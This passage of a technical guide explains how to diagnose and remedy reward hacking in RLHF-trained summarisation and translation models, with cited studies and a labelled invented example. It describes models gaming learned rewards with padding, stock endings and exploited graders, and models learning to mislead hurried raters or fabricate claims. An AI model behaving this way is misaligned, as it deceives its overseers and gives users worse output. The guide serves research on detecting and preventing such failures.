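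For English–Japanese translation, the overlap metrics were the misleading ones. Smaller models never overtook larger ones on BLEU, but human annotators gave a seven-billion-parameter model's selected translations an average score of 67.4, compared with 60.2 for single translations from a model twice as large. A team should therefore use at least one learned metric and one overlap metric.

If every independent evaluator scores the disputed checkpoint below the starting model, a proxy failure is likely. If their scores all rise, the falling task metric probably reflects paraphrase or a change of style. If their scores rise and then fall, the disputed checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one, and the later steps of the test should cover both.

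### Step 2: Plot simple properties of the text

Many of the exploits in earlier sections would have shown up in a plot of something a short program can count.

| Property | Simple measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words per output, and the share of very short or long outputs | Two-token summaries, padded translations |
| Repetition | Share of three-word sequences that repeat within an output | Repeated critiques |
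| Copying | Share of four-word sequences that also occur in the source | Summaries that copy an article's opening |
| Language | Share of sentences in the wrong language | Answers in English to a request for German |
| Formatting and phrases | Share of outputs with bullet points, or with each common opening or ending | Ellipses in most translations |

The team should plot the spread of each property as well as its average, because the average may not reveal a few very long outputs among many normal ones. The plots should include only the text that the reward scored. During the training of Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), responses quickly grew longer, but most of the growth was in the reasoning before the final answer. The reward model received only the answer, so the developers did not consider this growth reward hacking.

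When the scored text grows, a comparison run can show whether the growth was necessary. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO increased Qwen3-8B's average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the reward according to length achieved comparable or better results with 1,178 tokens, so the extra tokens from ordinary GRPO added little that the benchmark could measure.

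### Step 3: Read the outputs blind

A property that changed during training is only a possible exploit, and the worst exploit may be one that nobody thought to measure. To find it, the team calculates how much the reward and the metric changed on each input between the starting model and the disputed checkpoint. It standardises both changes and picks perhaps 50 inputs where the reward rose most relative to the metric. Shu and colleagues' 40 disagreements were a sample of this kind. Such extreme cases can't show how common a fault is, so the team also needs at least 100 inputs chosen at random.

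Someone other than the two readers should shuffle the two models' outputs together and remove the scores and model names. The readers then record faults separately before comparing notes. For summaries, they should check each sentence against the source, because *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that people's faithfulness labels for whole summaries can misrepresent individual sentences.

An LLM judge can help choose what to read, but it can't replace human readers. *Averaging Bias* reports a blind check of 100 summaries averaging about five sentences, in which the most accurate judge disagreed with the human annotator on 10–14% of sentences. At an error rate of 10%, a judge would get at least one sentence wrong in 41% of five-sentence summaries.

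Published checks are often narrower than this. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to cover the topics of several source articles. A language model extracted topic phrases from the articles and the summary, and the reward measured how closely they matched. A model could exploit this reward by repeating topic words, so two authors examined 200 random summaries and found no such pattern. ROUGE rose in this experiment, so there was no mismatch to explain, but a team with a disputed run might well rely on the same check.

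If a fault affects a share $p$ of outputs, the chance that 200 random outputs contain no example is $(1-p)^{200}$.

| True share of faulty outputs | Chance that 200 outputs contain none |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 1.5% | 5% |
| 5% | Less than 0.01% |

If readers find no faults in 200 outputs, we can rule out a fault rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. If they notice only half of the faults, the limit is about 3%. Both limits are low enough to rule out an exploit like the wrong-language translations, which affected most outputs.

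The limit applies only to the fault the readers looked for. Readers who don't check the source articles can spot repeated words in a summary but will miss invented facts. Reading only the trained model's summaries also can't show whether they are better than the starting model's. Li and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-4.1, which preferred the trained model on 79 of 100 news examples with the summaries in one order and on 69 with the order reversed.

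### Step 4: Match the outputs on the suspect feature

If the trained model writes longer summaries and also gets higher rewards, comparing outputs of equal length shows how much of the gain depends on length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, sorted outputs into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the two models' average rewards within each group. With $n_b$ for the number of outputs in group $b$, the gain at equal length is

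$$\frac{\sum_b n_b\,(\bar R_b^{\text{trained}}-\bar R_b^{\text{start}})}{\sum_b n_b}.$$

They applied this to PPO runs on three kinds of task.

| Task | Average length, tokens | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of gain left after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to general questions | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
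| Assistant conversations | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure is based on few real matches, because the trained model's answers to general questions were mostly much longer than the starting model's. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer. The share of the gain left after matching rose to 15%, but most of it still came from length.

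Matching outputs by length across different inputs can also mislead, because the starting model's longest answers may be responses to questions that need long answers. It is better to sample several outputs from each model for every input and pair those closest in length. If few inputs produce a close pair, the two models' output lengths barely overlap, and the team should rely on the edits in step 5.

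The matched pairs need quality ratings as well as rewards. A reward gain that disappears at equal length isn't evidence of hacking if readers wanted longer text, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers partly did. Singhal and colleagues trained a model with length as its only reward. On general questions, language models simulating annotators preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues warn that these simulated annotators may favour length too.

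### Step 5: Edit the feature in and out

Matching can't separate the suspect feature from everything that tends to accompany it. Editing can, if the edit changes nothing else. The quantity of interest is the average effect of the feature on the reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big],$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y(1)$ is the text with the feature and $Y(0)$ is the same text without it.

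The team can delete some features, such as a stock opening. For others, it needs a language model to rewrite the text, and the rewriter usually changes more than it should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with one. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review scored −7.6 before the edit and −5.6 after it, so the reward model seemed to penalise opening vowels by two points.

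Their remedy is to rewrite twice. They had GPT-4o restore the vowel, then compared the second rewrite with the first instead of the original. Both rewrites lacked typos and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was correctly zero. On several real reward models, simply comparing long and short texts gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than double rewriting did. A team that relied on the simple comparison might therefore blame length for a problem with another cause.

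Double rewriting works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and if those changes affect the reward independently of the feature. But removing a feature may be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated ordinary rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. A method that first located the relevant evidence in the text narrowed the gap, with ratings of 9.60 and 9.32.

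Automatic checks can remove the worst edits. *DynaCF* (2026) requires an edited answer to keep at least 55% of its tokens by default and, in structured subjects such as mathematics, to keep all its numbers. But an edit that deletes "not" would pass such checks, so people still need to compare a sample of edited texts with the originals, without seeing the rewards. If adding the feature raises the score but readers find the text no better, the reward gives the feature too much weight.

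The edit also shows how much of the run's reward gain comes from the feature. If a feature raises the reward by 0.3 and its frequency rises from 10% to 70%, it adds about 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the average reward. That would be almost all of a total gain of 0.20, but if the reward rose by 2.0, most of the gain must have come from something else the model learned.

### Step 6: Compare with the starting model in a blind human test

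Raters should see the source and two outputs in random order, one from the disputed checkpoint and one from the starting model. They should be able to declare a tie. They should also answer separate questions about accuracy, coverage and fluency, because an overall preference alone could hide a loss of accuracy if fluency improved. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), blind raters scored human summaries above language models' summaries for informativeness and faithfulness, but below summaries from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence.

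Suppose the trained model wins 230 of 400 untied pairs, or 57.5%. If the models were equally good, the standard error of the win rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}}=0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points. The result is therefore $z=7.5/2.5=3.0$ standard errors above 50%. Equally good models would produce a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about three times in a thousand.

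To plan a test, the team needs to know how many pairs would detect a difference of a given size. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximation

$$n\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the distance of the true win rate from one half. It assumes a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

| True win rate | Untied pairs needed |
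|---|---|
| 65% | 117 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 57.5% | 468 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52.5% | 4,208 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 114 observations, for a 65% win rate. If raters declare a tie in 30% of cases, getting 468 untied pairs takes about 670 comparisons. Repeated judgments of the same pair add less information than judgments of new pairs. If three raters judge each pair and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, 400 judgments are worth only about 200 independent ones, and the $z$ of 3.0 falls to 2.1.

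Lee suggests estimating the difference with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one of Lee's examples, a 56% win rate in 50 judgments implies a full test of 731 judgments. But a pilot of that size has a standard error of seven points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. Deciding what difference would matter and sizing the test to detect it is safer.

Many published human evaluations are too small to test a disputed run. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median human evaluation covered 100 texts and only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated that, for summarisers whose ROUGE-1 recall differed by one or two points, an evaluation of 100 texts would detect a real difference in human ratings about 20% of the time, and one of 500 texts about half the time.

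A result near 50% doesn't prove that quality stayed flat. With 200 wins in 400 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 55%. The team can call quality flat only if it decided beforehand that a difference of five points either way wouldn't matter.

### When raters are wrong

Raters can agree poorly even without an exploit. In data that *Rating Roulette* (2025) examined, agreement between experts and crowdworkers rating the same summaries was at most 0.247, where 1 is perfect. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a simple attention check, although the researchers had screened them and offered a bonus for passing. Removing unreliable raters can also change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators from data on harmful content reversed the majority label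 for 18.6% of prompts.

A more serious problem arises if training makes mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning on a general reward model, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although its accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

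Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward model never saw the passage, and the model being trained saw an extract too short to answer 86–88% of the questions. It could therefore learn to sound right much more easily than to answer correctly. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that could read them, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

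Their result undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such misleading answers, but Wen and colleagues' raters still accepted most of the wrong answers they saw from the trained model. Raters in a hurry could make the same mistake with any model that has learned to write persuasively.

Other experiments give reason to take the risk seriously. In a study of 200 participants in *RLHS* (2025), users became significantly less satisfied with a shopping assistant trained on immediate feedback once they learned how their choices had turned out. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models trained only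 to change a listener's beliefs went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six.

A human comparison could favor the worse model if raters miss more of its errors. Suppose the starting model makes errors in 20% of its summaries and raters catch 60% of them, while the trained model makes errors in 30% and raters catch 35%. Raters then see errors in 12% of the starting model's summaries and 10.5% of the trained model's, so the trained model looks more accurate.

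The team can test for this by planting known errors, such as a wrong date or name, in some outputs from both models. If raters catch clearly fewer of them in the trained model's text, the win rate isn't reliable. Giving raters more time and asking them to find the supporting passage for particular claims should help. Spot checks by developers may not help, because a persuasive answer can mislead developers too, as Wen and colleagues point out.

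### What automatic detectors can do

A team could also ask a language model to find reward hacking, which might save some of this work. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets and tested six models, without extra training, on 5,021 tasks with responses. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had a ROC-AUC of 0.962 out of 1 and an accuracy of 93.1%. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean responses, compared with 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano.

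Accuracy varied with the kind of hacking. Qwen 3.5 Flash was right about 95% of the time on style gaming, the category closest to most disputes about BLEU and ROUGE. On two sets of long tool-use records, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources. Training a detector didn't reliably help with new material. A smaller Qwen model improved on five of six sources that Quan and colleagues had left out of its training, but its ROC-AUC on the sixth fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

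These results probably overstate what a detector could do with an ordinary summarisation run. In one of the largest sources, the prompt names the metric that the response can exploit. A news article and its summary contain no such clue, and a detector that doesn't know what the reward scores too highly can only look for generally suspicious writing. The current release also includes only one form of style gaming, which is padding.

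When exploits are rare, a detector's false alarms can also outnumber its correct flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 3.5% of clean outputs. Among 10,000 outputs with 100 exploits, it flags 90 exploits and about 350 clean outputs, so only about one flag in five is correct. The detector is still useful for choosing outputs to read in step 3. A rise in its flag rate from the starting model to the trained one is also worth investigating, even if many of the flags are wrong.

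### An invented run, from dispute to verdict

This example and its numbers are invented. A team trains a news summariser with PPO on a reward model learned from human preferences. The reward rises throughout, ROUGE-1 falls, and both changes recur across five seeds. A control run with random rewards loses only half a point of ROUGE-1.

For step 1, the team chooses a classifier that checks whether the article supports the summary and an LLM judge that compares each checkpoint with the starting model. Neither shares a base model or training data with the reward model. For step 2, the team plots the properties in the earlier table and finds that length and one kind of ending change, while repetition, copying and language hardly change.

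| | Starting model | Midway checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-1 | 41.0 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Supported by the article, according to the classifier | 82% | 86% | 74% |
| Wins against starting model, according to the judge | – | 60% | 51% |
| Average length, words | 52 | 53 | 65 |
| Ends with a sentence about wider significance | 4% | 9% | 68% |

In step 3, two people read the 50 summaries where reward and ROUGE diverge most and 100 random ones, mixed with the starting model's summaries of the same articles. They find good paraphrases in the body of many summaries, which explains some of the lost ROUGE. They also find endings such as "The decision highlights growing concerns about public safety", which often have no basis in the article.

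For step 4, the team samples eight summaries per article from each model and compares only those without such an ending. The trained model's summaries still get 0.4 points more reward, and readers slightly prefer them, so the model has also learned something useful.

For step 5, the team deletes the ending from 200 summaries without rewriting the rest. The reward falls by an average of 1.2 points. The Bradley–Terry model predicts from a gap of that size that 77% of people will prefer the version with the ending. In a blind comparison, readers prefer it in only 72 of 180 untied pairs, or 40%. The reward clearly overrates the ending. Because the ending became 64 percentage points more common during training, it accounts for about 1.2 × 0.64 = 0.77 points of the 1.2-point gain in reward.

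In step 6, raters compare the final model's summaries with the starting model's on 500 new articles, with one rater per article. They declare 100 ties and prefer the final model in 170 of the other 400 pairs (42.5%), which is three standard errors below 50%. The raters also catch 41 of 50 planted errors in the starting model's summaries and 39 of 50 in the final model's, so there is no sign that training made errors much harder to see.

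The verdict is reward hacking because quality fell while the reward rose and the outputs gained a feature that the reward overrates. If deleting the ending had left the reward unchanged, the run would still have been a proxy failure, but the team would have had no evidence that this ending was an exploit. In the human comparison, 230 wins instead of 170 would have reversed the verdict. Training would then have produced better summaries despite the lower ROUGE, although the reward model would still have had a flaw to fix.

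## Stopping earlier, constraining the model or repairing the reward

The invented summariser got worse only late in its run. At the midway checkpoint, the LLM judge still preferred its summaries to the starting model's, and few of them had the overrated ending. The team could go back to that checkpoint, train again under a tighter constraint, or repair the reward model before training further. The choice depends on what caused the decline and on how quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point.

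### Quality against distance

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labellers compare each model's summaries with the references. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model kept predicting improvement, but the labellers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

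Repeating such comparisons for dozens of runs would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the measure of quality. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

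$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both must be fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ with a gain of $a^2/4b$, and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ with a gain of $b$ times that distance.

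The next table uses illustrative values: $a=1$ and $b=0.1$ for best-of-n, and $a=1$ and $b=0.4$ for reinforcement learning.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.10 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 2.48 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.10 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.40 | 0.07 |

Best-of-n peaks at $d=5$ with a gain of 2.5, and reinforcement learning peaks near $d=4.5$ with a gain of about 1.8. Both curves are fairly flat around the peak. Compared with stopping reinforcement learning at its peak, stopping at $d=3$ lowers the gain by only 0.11, and stopping at $d=6$ lowers it by about 0.09. Continuing to $d=10$ lowers it by a full point. The model is then badly overoptimised but still better than the starting model, so it would not yet count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and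 colleagues' definition.

In practice, best-of-n selection might never reach its peak. Its KL divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 for 1,000 samples. With the values in the table, reaching the peak at $d=5$ would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be reused for the other.

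Small improvements to the reward model can allow much larger gains. In their reinforcement-learning runs, larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the best possible gain from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves the peak out to $d=10.3$.

### What later work has confirmed

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain, because it implies infinitely fast improvement at the very start of training.

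*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall in quality than for the formula's logarithmic term. In the same experiments, a correction for length changed the trade-off but did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

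The 2022 paper could not give a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026. In their idealised model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL divergence of at most $K$ and $M$ human comparisons, the gain in quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

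where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit arises because moving a short distance from the starting model allows only a little selection. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contain no information about the rest.

Once $K$ passes the second limit, further movement cannot raise the bound and may only exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about $\log 10$, or 2.3, so even a much larger dataset justifies only a slightly longer run. The formula doesn't give a stopping point because nobody knows $p$ for real prompts. Aouad and colleagues' experiments supported the predicted effect of data, but they used a reward model to judge quality and did not train any policies. There is still much less human evidence than synthetic evidence for the whole curve.

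### Choosing a checkpoint

Going back to an earlier checkpoint takes almost no work if the team has saved it. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so checkpoints saved at equal intervals are roughly evenly spaced in $d$. The best number of steps differs between models, though. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, for example, the largest model peaked much earlier than the smaller ones.

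In the invented run, the final model has the highest reward and the starting model has the highest ROUGE, but the independent evaluators favour the midway checkpoint, so choosing by either metric would be a mistake. The team should confirm the midway checkpoint in a blind comparison on new articles, since the best-scoring of several checkpoints often comes out ahead partly by chance.

An earlier checkpoint doesn't help if the exploit took hold before the model learned anything useful. In one of He and colleagues' translation runs, BLEURT declined without rising first. Using an earlier checkpoint also discards whatever the model learned later. In the invented example, the final model's summaries that lacked the stock ending were slightly better than the starting model's, so retraining with a repaired reward might produce a better model than the midway checkpoint.

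### What a KL penalty can and can't do

Gao and colleagues found that models had about the same gold score at a given KL divergence whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward at that divergence, which made the reward curve look better without improving the answers. They warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

Newer results suggest that a penalty can help even when runs are stopped early. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chatbots of three sizes and stopped each run early according to its win rate on the training prompts. The largest model, with three billion parameters, gave answers that beat the references 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. The penalty also helped the two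 smaller models, so its benefit seems to go beyond that of early stopping. Part of the difference may come from tuning, because they tried several penalty strengths for each model and kept the best.

A KL penalty strong enough to prevent hacking can also prevent learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model trained on programming problems with a grader it could exploit. Without a constraint, the hacking rate reached 49.8%. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but the model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's. In coding, a wrong program can pass a faulty test, so the trade-off between hacking and learning may differ for summaries.

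Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no gain in quality.

Suppose a scorer overrates one text in a million by 1,000 points. A model that writes such a text once in every 200 outputs gains five points of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.04. If the scorer instead overrates one text in a trillion by a million points, the model can gain the same five points at a KL divergence of less than 0.0001. In both cases, at least 99.5% of the outputs are unchanged.

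Some rewards could behave this way, but the ones that Kwa and colleagues tested did not. They examined two open reward models, and most of the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one reward model scored highly. A model that used the best of these in 1% of its outputs would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13.35.

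Their theorem shows that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit. They concede that real errors are probably not independent of quality. Capping the reward rules out the extreme case but doesn't prevent ordinary hacking. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku classifier could never give a score above 1, but the model still learned to end its invalid grids in 7.

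### Steering towards rewards that change slowly

Gradient regularisation constrains training in another way. It lets the model move far from its starting point but discourages it from settling where small changes to its parameters would change the reward sharply. The reasoning is that two nearly identical answers should be about equally good, so a big difference between their rewards is probably an error. With $J$ for the expected proxy reward and $\phi$ for the model's parameters, training maximises

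$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on steepness. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and compares the two.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with an LLM judge that was easy to fool. They trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. For comparison, they trained models with a program that checked the answers instead of the judge. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

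| Constraint | 0.5B model, LLM judge | 1.5B model, LLM judge | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a constraint, the judge's score rose sharply while the larger model's accuracy collapsed. The outputs filled with brackets and invented HTML tags. The same model reached 72.9% when a program checked its answers, so the judge's errors caused the collapse, not reinforcement learning alone. Gradient regularisation did best in every column, but training with the judge still produced a less accurate model than training with the program. The figures for the smaller model are averages over three seeds, while those for the larger one appear to come from single runs.

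The method also did better than a KL penalty for the chatbots. For the largest chatbot, its win rate was 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty. That comparison is weaker evidence because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so any bias in its preferences would have counted as quality.

A related technique keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces its reference model with the current model. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, with a large reward model as the judge. The win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model barely changed, from 82.5% to 82.0%. Resets require many more training steps than gradient regularisation. In one experiment, gradient regularisation lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step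 became only about 1% longer.

The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions, but words are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favour rewards that are wrong over a wide, flat region. The ellipses in Pang and colleagues' translations might be an example, since the scorer gave them nearly full marks almost wherever they appeared. None of the published tests used BLEU, ROUGE or human readers, so a team that tries the method on a translation or summarisation model still needs to check the outputs.

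### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each text with several reward models and uses their average, or the lowest score, as the reward. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes. If $s^2$ is the variance of the error they share and $e^2$ the variance of each model's own error, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$s^2+\frac{e^2}{k}.$$

If the two parts are equal, five models cut the total variance by 40%, and adding more can't cut it by more than half. Five reward models trained on the same mislabelled grids would all have accepted grids ending in 7.

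According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Coste et al. (2023) and Eisenstein et al. (2023) found that ensembles of reward models can slow reward hacking but not prevent it. Larger ensembles also need more compute, since each model has to score every output.

Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, choose one reward model for each prompt and update the choice during training. This method did better than ensembles and than any single reward model on chatbot and reasoning benchmarks. It should suit a team whose reward models have different strengths, such as one that handles news well and another that handles dialogue well.

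Fan, Ye and colleagues applied boosting to reward models in 2026. Boosting usually trains models one after another, with each focusing on the examples the earlier ones got wrong. In that form, it can correct mistakes that show up in the training comparisons, but not mistakes on texts unlike any in those comparisons or mistakes the annotators also made.

### Repairing the reward model

If the tests have identified an exploit, a specific repair is usually better than a general constraint. The simplest repair is a rule, such as the penalties for wrong languages and unusual lengths that fixed several translation models. Rules work only for features that a program can count.

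*HARVE* (2026) offers a cheap repair for a reward model that already exists. Such a model turns a text into a list of numbers $h$ and calculates the reward as the weighted sum $w\cdot h$. The method starts from pairs of a good text and a hacked one, keeps the pairs in which the hacked text gets the higher reward, and finds the average direction $v$ in which $h$ differs between them. It then removes some or all of that direction from the weights. For one direction of length 1, the new weights are

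$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha\,(w\cdot v)\,v.$$

At $\alpha=1$, moving a text along $v$ no longer changes its reward. The invented team could find $v$ by comparing summaries edited to include or omit the stock ending. Editing the reward model this way requires no retraining, but it also removes credit for anything good in the same direction, such as a final sentence that correctly reports what happens next. The team would have to test the edited reward model on ordinary summaries before using it.

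Adversarial training looks for texts that fool the reward model before the model in training learns to produce them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that adding such texts to the reward model's training data made it harder to hack and led to better models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that an LLM judge preferred models trained with reward models hardened by adversarial training, and that those models drifted less from their starting point. The most heavily hardened reward model did worse than the ordinary one on held-out comparisons but still produced a better model, so a team that chose reward models by held-out results alone would have rejected it.

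For rubric rewards, the criteria may need to change. Late in training, nearly all the answers are good by the original standard, so the distinctions that matter are between excellent answers and very good ones. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, used varied examples to write rubrics that draw these distinctions, and report much less overoptimisation.

### Fresh ratings of current outputs

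The most direct repair is to have people rate the model's current outputs and retrain the reward model on those ratings. Stiennon and colleagues did this by sending labellers large batches of comparisons and retraining on all the data collected so far. RIVAL's alternating training applies the same principle but uses model-written translations instead of human ratings.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a run covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gain should be

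$$d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

With $a=1$, $b=0.4$ and $d=4.5$, using four stages raises the predicted gain from 1.8 to 4.3. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances simply add. The formula must also break down when the stages become very short. Fresh ratings don't reduce the part of the error that slows improvement from the start, which is already included in $a$.

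The new ratings have to cover new texts. In the 2022 experiments, going over the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Pairs that differ only in the suspect feature are especially useful. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then scored both versions with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. When the edits made a summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training the next reward model on such pairs would teach it that longer is not always better.

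The drawback is how long rating takes. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the original training set. Fresh ratings also can't remove errors that raters keep making. If people can't spot invented facts in three minutes, more three-minute ratings will reinforce the problem, and the team needs better instructions, more time per text or expert raters.

### Matching the response to the cause

| What the tests found | What to try first | What probably won't help |
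|---|---|---|
| Quality rose, then fell | An earlier checkpoint | Training longer |
| An exploit that a program can count | A rule or an edit to the reward model | Averaging reward models that share the flaw |
| High rewards for bad texts unlike the reward's training data | Fresh ratings of those texts | More passes over the old comparisons |
| Reward models that disagree about the new outputs | An ensemble, or a different reward model for each kind of prompt | Relying on whichever gives the highest score |
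| A mistake that raters make too | Better instructions, more time or expert raters | More ratings of the same kind |
| Worse text but no overrated feature | A check of the data, decoding and training settings | Replacing the reward model |
| Better text and a lower BLEU or ROUGE | Keeping the model | Training towards the references |

The team in the invented run would use the midway checkpoint for now, provided it passes the blind comparison. They would also add the edited pairs to the reward model's training data and start a new run. A KL penalty or gradient regularisation could make that run safer, but neither would correct a reward model that adds 1.2 points for an ending most readers don't want.

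If blind raters prefer the trained model, and a test with planted errors shows that they miss no more of its mistakes than of the original model's, the right response is to keep the trained model and stop using BLEU or ROUGE to choose between its versions. Raising the scores by adding either metric to the reward could make the text worse. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to pick the best of many summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used their reward models.

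BLEU is still worth monitoring, because a sudden collapse, such as when a translation model switches to another language, needs investigating even if a slow decline has turned out to be harmless. A team that has to publish BLEU for comparison with older systems can report it beside the human evaluation result and explain why the two disagree.
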